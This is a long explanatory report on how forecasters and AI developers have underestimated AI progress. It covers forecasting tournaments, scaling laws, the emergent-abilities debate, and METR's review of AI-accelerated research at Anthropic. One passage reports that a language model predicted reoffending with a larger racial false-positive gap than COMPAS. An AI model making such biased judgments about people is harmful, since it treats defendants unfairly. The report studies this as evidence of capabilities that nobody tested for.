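Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gets a logarithmic score of −3.8 and the other group's 8.6% gets −2.5, where closer to zero is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored −0.7. AI systems still failed the hardest problem at the 2025 Olympiad, but a year later several got perfect scores, according to Planned Obsolescence.

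The superforecasters were off partly because they hadn't kept up with recent results. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva's score of 50% came out around the time they were answering. They may not have had time to consider it, and they raised their forecasts later in the tournament. The experts didn't make the same mistake.

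Discussion between the tournament's experts and superforecasters may have made one forecast worse. Both groups ended up predicting that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. The Planned Obsolescence essay called this far too low and predicted that the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2025. A reader of the essay found in the tournament's full report that the experts had started with much higher estimates and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters, who raised theirs only a little.

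The experts' advantage was confined to certain subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions favored these formulas because they were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend formula.

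The forecasters who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not timid about technology in general. The superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

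The tournament also didn't settle whose fears about AI are most reasonable, because the people who were most accurate about the near future didn't tend toward any particular view of the long-term risks.

### The Institute's expert panel

Since 2025 the Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the Institute asked them about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of those hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

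OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, this suggests that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That seems right, but 33% meant solving 5 of 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. One or two lucky solutions can therefore change the score a lot, and later sets may be harder. The forecast for 2026 is still wrong, because the question counts the best score on any set.

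A forecast from the spring of 2026 is harder to judge. The panel predicted what METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete four times out of five, would be at the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

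The experts expected an increase of 1.9 hours to take about eight months, but 1.6 hours of it came in under three weeks. Neither forecast is too low yet, because 3.1 hours is still below both. Some of the increase may also have happened inside Anthropic before anyone answered the survey, since METR's chart shows when METR measures a model rather than when the company built it. But the forecast will be too low unless progress almost stops for the rest of the year.

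### When forecasters got it right, or expected too much

Forecasters look much more accurate in a survey about 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people for their predictions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reviewed the results with the survey's organisers.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; skilled humans = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
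| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

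The first two forecasts were almost exactly right, but the group was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. In its review, Epoch doubts that faulty questions held the scores down, because probably only 5% to 10% of the questions are faulty and at least one model has solved 87% of the benchmark. On Cybench, many respondents wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

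There are two reasons not to be too impressed by these forecasts. First, OpenAI's o3 model, announced around the time of the survey, raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. The organisers later updated the starting values, so some respondents only had to predict a rise from 24% to 40%. Second, the respondents were unusual, in that half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This made them much less likely than Steinhardt's forecasters to underestimate AI. Still, respondents who expected such machines after 2030 predicted the benchmark scores about as well.

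Even this group badly underestimated revenue. Respondents were given a starting figure that was several months old, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Had they tripled the true figure, which was the high end of the growth they had in mind, they would have forecast about $19 billion, so the old figure explains only a small part of the error.

The respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training in the field.

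*AI 2027* is the best-known case of forecasters expecting too much. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the scenario in April 2025. It described AI taking over all coding at a leading company in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent, far beyond human ability, within the year. Co-author Eli Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that these dates were similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. Lifland's own median for when AI would take over coding was 2030.

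AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) grades the AI 2027 scenario by pace. If an improvement predicted to take six months takes nine, progress is running at two-thirds of the predicted speed. The paper put the overall pace at about 65%. The scenario had the best model scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual record was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

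The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Nearly half of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, and counting each prediction equally gives 75%. The grade for time horizons depends on which curve is used, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but slightly ahead of the curve the authors say their model actually implied.

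In August the forecasters graded their own scenario again, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts progress at between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. This grade is higher than the last one, but they had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so it doesn't prove that progress sped up. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would take over coding in mid-2027. That is a few months later than the scenario predicted, but much earlier than people expected if they thought the whole scenario was decades away.

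Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their forecast dates later during 2025. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI taking over coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Other forecasters have overestimated the pace of AI progress too. An older analysis of AI questions on Metaculus found weak evidence that its users had expected more progress than occurred. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of the essay's eight main predictions to be on track, four to be undecided, and one, that freely available models would fall behind, to be clearly wrong.

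Some bold predictions are too vague for any measurement to confirm or refute. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute as saying that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines.

### The slow view

The experts on the Institute's panel still expect AGI to be decades away. The spring 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

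News reports often omit that the experts' forecast is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Once the 20% chance that it won't is included, the forecast implies about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

These dates don't contradict fast progress on benchmarks. The definition covers every office occupation, and a model can excel at contest problems while failing at ordinary parts of many jobs. The question also concerns what a panel will agree on, which may lag behind what the systems can do. According to a discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute has already had to correct how it presented another question in which panellists predicted what others would conclude.

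The panel's record on benchmarks gives us some reason to doubt its date for AGI, since the experts' errors on AI have mostly been in one direction. But nobody has shown how an error about programming problems in 2026 translates into an error about 2050. Over nine months, the experts' average forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040 rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale.

### Which way do forecasters err?

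Forecasters have most clearly underestimated AI progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics, exams and hacking contests. They have also underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

Forecasts have more often overshot when the outcome depended on people and institutions noticing AI. The public has worried less than the AI Digest's respondents expected. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2026 China would merge its AI projects and the leading American company would tighten its security, but its authors concede that neither seems to have happened. Progress on robots and on altered images was also slower than forecasters expected. Exceptions include SWE-bench Verified among the easily checked tasks and revenue among the social outcomes.

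Accuracy has also varied by who made the forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd in his own forecasts from March 2025. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Things they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. Todd's conclusion fits the tournament results, but 18 months is a short period and gives only weak evidence about the accuracy of the same leaders' predictions for the next decade.

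Forecasts of AI's skill at forecasting have also underestimated its progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts that the statistician Nate Silver predicted AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to need one or two. In July 2026 an analysis by the Institute suggested that AI had already matched superforecasters on its changing set of questions. In September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

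Forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead seem to have improved since 2021. Steinhardt first thought the MATH forecasts were too bold, but both 2023 results fell well inside his own range, and the AI Digest's respondents were close on most of their benchmarks. But Steinhardt and these respondents followed AI closely and had seen the earlier surprises. The broader expert panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025 was still far too low, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from forecasters learning and how much from asking different people.

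Wider ranges would help more than a different central guess. For the 2024 MATH record, Steinhardt and the experts in the persuasion tournament had almost the same median, 80.7% and 80%. His 95th percentile was 97.5%, and theirs was 95%. By August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave a 15% chance that the record would exceed the experts' 95th percentile, but only a 7% chance that it would exceed his.

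## Why are the people who build AI systems surprised by them?

Builders predict a model's loss, which is its average error when it guesses the next word, very well, but they can't tell from the loss which tasks the model will be able to do. They can therefore still be surprised, although they ought to be harder to surprise than forecasters who see only published scores, because they choose how to train their models and can test them privately.

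### Smooth averages, sudden abilities

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss falls by training models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, provided the other ingredients kept up. Researchers often add a floor to the formula, because nobody could guess every next word even with unlimited compute:

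L = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the floor, and A and α are the fitted constants. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this as a local fit to data rather than a universal law, because different experiments give different slopes.

Even the formula for the average has misled people. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase a model's parameters much faster than its training data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that developers had followed the earlier advice and trained models such as GPT-3 on too little data.

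The larger problem is that any single task contributes very little to the average error, as Ganguli and colleagues described in 2022. Suppose one word in 10,000 of the test text is the answer to a sum, and a model's error on those words falls from 3 to 0. The model has gone from failing at sums to getting them all right, but its average error has fallen by only 0.0003, too little for a developer watching the loss to notice.

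Besides GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, the paper gives two other examples. Versions of DeepMind's model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30% on MMLU, little better than guessing, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Google models that wrote short programs barely improved over a hundredfold increase in size, but then a doubling from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters raised the share of correct programs from 6% to 13%.

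### The dispute over emergent abilities

Later in 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and concluded that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from small models. This worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might also appear unpredictably.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had created most of the jumps. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes the task with probability p^20.

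| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 50% | about one in a million |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a task has 20 steps and every step must be correct, raising the accuracy per step from 90% to 99% lifts success from about 12% to about 82%. As the model improves steadily, a graph of completed tasks stays flat for a long time and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with 80% accuracy per step has roughly a 31% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 such tasks, which would make it seem to have no ability at all.

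Schaeffer and his colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored answers by how many digits were wrong, instead of by whether the whole answer was right, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. With many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. OpenAI offered only four sizes of the model, with nothing between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a steady rise would have looked like a leap anyway.

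Schaeffer and his colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric," Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, his university's AI institute.

That was too strong. The formula assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, which the paper admits isn't true. Wei and colleagues had also anticipated part of the argument, pointing out that many emergent abilities appear on multiple-choice questions, where a model makes one choice rather than writing a long answer that could be partly right. Schaeffer replied that multiple-choice marking is all-or-nothing too. On tests where the performance of Google's LaMDA models seemed to jump, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which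 accounts for the probability the model gave the right answer. Even so, Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists didn't think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

Schaeffer himself then found, with Schoelkopf and colleagues, that better scoring doesn't make multiple-choice results easy to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that the results also depend on how much probability a model gives the wrong answers. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 2% and the likeliest wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The right answer's probability has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model now picks the wrong answer.

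To see how common this was, researchers measured how closely results on each question of a science test tracked compute. About 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 before the researchers took the wrong answers into account, but only about 40% did afterwards. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlations.

All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the famous jumps but not all the unpredictability. Lourie and colleagues reached much the same view in their 2026 survey of the field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

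### Why a smooth curve can still surprise people

Gradual improvement in digits or steps is little help to someone who needs the whole task done. A program with one fatal error in 20 lines doesn't run, and an attacker who gets 19 of 20 steps right usually hasn't broken in. In both cases, a rise in whole-task success from 12% to 82% is a real change in what the model can do, and the all-or-nothing score measures it correctly.

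Schaeffer's argument gives developers a better measure to track, accuracy per step, but a small error in forecasting it can become a large error in forecasting success on a long task. Suppose a developer forecasts 97% accuracy per step and the model reaches 99%. On a 20-step task, the developer would expect 54% success and get 82%. On a 100-step task, they would expect 5% and get 37%. Models can sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes, which makes the calculation even harder.

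Developers also can't track a model's performance on a task they haven't thought of. Ganguli and colleagues showed this with an application they considered plainly unsuitable for AI. They gave language models short descriptions of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, an algorithm built to score that risk. When the description mentioned race, the model's false-positive rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, a larger gap than COMPAS produced. Nobody had set out to build this ability, so a company would have had little reason to test for it.

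### Learning long after memorising

Some abilities appear late in training, when the model seems to have stopped learning. The clearest example is grokking, which OpenAI researchers discovered by leaving an experiment running. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) also found in *Grokking* that networks with smaller training sets needed more training before they could solve new examples.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) offered an explanation based on the overall size of a network's parameters. Plotted against that size, the error on training examples looks like an L, high when the parameters are very small and low for everything larger. The error on new examples looks more like a U, low only at intermediate sizes.

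A network that starts with large parameters can quickly get every training example right by memorising. Many training methods also shrink the parameters a little at each step. The network may show no visible progress for a long time, until its parameters are small enough for its error on new examples to drop.

Liu and colleagues provided good evidence for this explanation by using it to produce delayed learning on images, language and molecules, and to remove the delay from the arithmetic tasks where it had first appeared. However, these experiments were small, and a network trained repeatedly on the same few thousand sums is quite unlike a frontier model trained on much of the internet. Grokking shows that a flat test score doesn't mean learning has finished, but it is weaker evidence about why frontier models surprise their builders.

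### Gains after training

Much larger surprises can come after the expensive part of training is over. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as better prompts, access to a web browser, and picking the best of several answers. They converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost.

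These figures are now old and come from a review of published results, and each technique helps on only some tasks. But the figures explain why a developer can test a model honestly and still underestimate it. Months later, customers, hobbyists or criminals may find, at little cost, a technique that the developer missed.

Asking a model to write out its reasoning is the simplest example. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Wei and colleagues found that on mathematical word problems, such prompts beat ordinary ones only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters. A researcher who tried this on a small model would have seen no benefit and might reasonably have given up.

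Those thresholds can move, though. One team found that training models to follow instructions made them worse if they had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Soon afterwards, another team found that this kind of training improved smaller models with a different design.

Models can also do better with more computing time per question. The simplest way to use that time is to let them try repeatedly, which works well when the user can check each attempt. If the tries were independent, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time would solve it at least once in 50 tries about 92% of the time. In practice they aren't fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, measured the effect on programming problems and found that extra attempts gave a bigger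 boost to models trained with more compute. A company that tests its models with one try per problem may therefore underestimate the strongest ones the most.

### New training methods

Scaling laws for the loss describe how well a model learns to imitate text. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model instead attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, for example by running the code the model wrote, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A formula fitted to errors on ordinary text gives little information about how much a model can improve this way.

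In an early case, AlphaGo Zero improved at Go so quickly through self-play that it surprised its own designers. Later, OpenAI's o3, trained partly by reinforcement learning, raised the record on FrontierMath from about 2% to roughly a quarter of the problems. Extending the trend from earlier models would not have predicted this jump. Outsiders can't tell how much of it came from the training method and how much from letting o3 think for longer.

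### Straight lines through curved trends

People also make the simpler mistake of expecting next year's progress to be about as large as last year's. That estimate is far too low when a quantity multiplies every year.

Ganguli and colleagues reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in a decade. If growth was steady, compute rose about 3.5-fold each year. A planner who assumed it rose by the same amount each year would predict about half of the next year's true figure and a fifth of the figure for the year after. The low forecast in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for the cost of 2030's largest training run looks like this kind of error, although the participants could have reached it in other ways.

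A careful extrapolation can also fail if it assumes that only one thing will change. Ganguli and colleagues plotted how well language models of different sizes predicted people's film ratings. The trend implied that a model would need 800 trillion parameters, over 4,000 times as many as GPT-3, to match the best specialised system. They concluded that no company would build such a model soon. But their calculation was for models with no special training for the task, and they noted that a fine-tuned model might justify the expense.

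### Failures, secrets and unwritten forecasts

Specialists know in detail why their last attempt failed, which can make them too sure that the next one will fail. In a test called Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when its prompt included a single example. Its designers suggested that this might be because it was designed to read text in only one direction, and they proposed building a model that reads in both.

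GPT-3's designers were wrong about what it would take to beat chance on this test. Wei and colleagues recount that Google's PaLM did so with the same one-way design and about eight times the training compute. The designers believed in scale more than almost anyone, and they still underestimated it here. This is only one case, but Tesauro had similar doubts that a program could learn backgammon from random play.

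Secrecy keeps other researchers behind. In early 2022 the largest language models that were free to download had 11 to 20 billion parameters, while companies had built models with 100 to 530 billion. An academic working with the free models could not have studied an ability like GPT-3's three-digit addition, which hardly existed in smaller models. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 came from an unreleased model, so most experts could not adjust their expectations beforehand.

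Researchers could learn from their mistakes if they wrote down what they expected, but few do. OpenAI partly did this for GPT-4, predicting its results on a set of programming problems using models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* that this forecast covered only part of the problem set, and that the method could not predict the rest.

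### Can builders predict task scores in advance?

Predictions of how models will perform on specific tasks have often been unreliable, and since 2025 several teams have tried to improve them. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%) as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

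Small changes in a study's set-up could matter as much as the task. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The two studies used different model designs and question formats, and one offered fewer answer choices.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, got much better results by predicting scores directly from compute. Their formula is

−ln Q = A / C^α

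where Q is the share of questions a model gets right, adjusted for guessing, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. It produces an S-shaped curve. With made-up constants, a model might score 0.2%, then 5%, 22%, 47% and 69% as compute rises tenfold each time. Someone who had seen only the first two scores and drawn a straight line would expect about 10% next, less than half the true figure.

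The team fitted this formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on grade-school mathematics problems.

That is accurate enough to help a company plan an ordinary training run. However, the method ignores any model that scores less than 5 points above chance, because scores that low are too noisy to fit, and this excludes the cases people worry about. On GPT-3's three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model, at 8%, would have been the only usable point before the largest model, and one point is not enough to fit two constants. The largest model also took about 13 times as much compute as the 13-billion one, a jump twice as large as the Apple team had tested.

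Xu and colleagues at ByteDance tried to get around the problem of low scores. They asked each of their small models every question 100 times and grouped the questions by how the success rate changed with model size. They discarded groups with no usable trend, made predictions for the rest, and estimated the full score by assuming the discarded questions would improve along with the others. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average prediction error on eight benchmarks, including MATH, was 1.55%.

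The assumption seems reasonable for ordinary exam questions, where hard problems usually resemble easier ones. It would be much riskier for a dangerous ability that no small model had shown.

Another approach is to forecast with a neural network. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one trained on the records of many openly available models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula, and it also worked on kinds of models it had not been trained on. But it needs a model's earlier scores to predict later ones, so it is more useful for monitoring a training run than for deciding whether to start it.

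These teams also disagree about whether loss is a reliable measure of ability. Lourie and colleagues cite recent evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities when they are trained on the same data. Xu and colleagues found that, at the same loss, smaller models outscored larger ones on a Chinese exam benchmark. Even if the evidence Lourie and colleagues cite holds up, it is of limited help when companies keep changing their training data.

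Experiments with small models could make more forecasts possible, but they need more care than researchers usually take. Lourie and colleagues tested models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They could not see the scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings for each size, and it was accurate only when they tried 256. Even then, small errors grew as they extrapolated, so they recommend using such experiments to understand how models behave as they grow, rather than to calculate exact results.

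The most direct attempt to predict a sudden ability is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026). Its experiments used 30 small language models that were identical except for their random starting point. All of them learned to continue a repeated pattern, but at different times. Each first had to develop a simpler component that looks back at the previous word. The timing of this component predicted almost perfectly which models would learn the skill early and which late. It typically gave 975 training steps of warning, about 15% of the whole run.

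The warning sign could also give false alarms. In an artificial language where looking back at the previous word was useful in itself, the component appeared in all ten models that the experimenters had prevented from learning the full skill. A stricter rule, which also checked for other parts of the mechanism, gave no false alarms. Both rules work only if researchers already know which ability to look for and how a network builds it. They know this for a few simple skills in small models, but not for most of the abilities that would matter in a frontier model.

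## Is AI now speeding up its own development faster than expected?

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of new models. If this speeds up research, each model helps its builders finish the next one sooner, and forecasts based on past progress will be too low. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have reached that point. In November 2026 the public got its best evidence yet on whether AI has already sped up their progress. Anthropic had let METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, examine its internal data, and OpenAI published its own figures.

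### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR at length, lists what they could see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, how much code Anthropic's staff were producing, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on an agreed range of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones.

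METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, then at 1.9 times that rate it rises by 19 points a year, which would once have taken 1.9 years. This is why METR said that Anthropic had made roughly two years of historical progress in one. At the low end of the interval, one year would equal 18 months of earlier progress, and at the high end, almost three years.

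Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the 1.5 to 2.8 above, which covers only the uncertainty in the index trend and not the possibility that the index is a poor guide to ability.

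METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also considered this number very uncertain. If the estimate is right, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. METR thought other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

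Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had said about six times. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because one employee's speed-up is not the same as the company's. That seems right, since Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast.

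### What readers can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose which ones relied on the removed material. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews.ch), which reprints METR's summary in German, includes METR's admission that the public has to trust its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

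Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The argument is reasonable, but it also suits the company, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material would have helped a competitor.

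Anyone can compare the released Claude models on public benchmarks to see roughly how fast they improved. The 1.9 figure depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released, so nobody outside the company can recompute it, and the 80% figure is even harder to check. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its safety policy. That policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

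### What had researchers expected?

METR wrote that a substantial acceleration would be surprising. Research tends to bring diminishing returns, and AI progress depends heavily on growing compute, so if compute isn't growing faster, something else must grow remarkably fast to compensate. But METR had not ruled out such an acceleration. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and criticised it for overlooking the possibility that AI speeds up research substantially before fully automating it.

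Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar estimate, with engineering sped up 1.6 times but overall progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of the work of improving algorithms, which also needs compute for experiments. Better algorithms, in turn, account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from bigger training runs and more data.

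A simple formula shows how much gets lost on the way:

g = s · P^λ + (1 − s)

Here g is the new pace of progress relative to an old pace of 1, P is the factor by which each researcher's output grows, s is the share of progress that comes from better algorithms, and λ measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to extra research labour when compute for experiments stays the same. If s is 0.7 and λ is 0.5, a value chosen purely for illustration, doubling every researcher's output raises the pace to 0.7 × 1.41 + 0.3, or about 1.3. To double the pace, each researcher's output would have to grow nearly sixfold.

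Anthropic had reported merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that if the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagreed, and he noted that Claude had checked his mathematics but a second human hadn't. Even if Kwa was right, doubled output gives a pace of only about 1.3 in the example above, which is the top of Greenblatt's range.

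METR's central estimate is much higher than that. The figure most comparable to Greenblatt's forecast is the part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, about 1.7. But if the true acceleration were 1.3, which would not have surprised METR, AI's part would be about 1.24, and his forecast would have been right. The forecast was probably too low, but the evidence doesn't yet establish a capability surprise.

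Anthropic had less reason to be surprised. McCandlish said the company had set up METR's review earlier in the year because it expected further acceleration. Its September technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which grades each kind of AI research work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of this work led by Claude rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of it had reached AL5.

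The index records who does the work, so it doesn't show how fast research is advancing. Agents may be leading tasks that never took people long, or tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. The index also uses AI systems to evaluate work done by AI, which Anthropic acknowledges is awkward.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A follow-up with the same main title, dated 18 November, estimated how often agents finished tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

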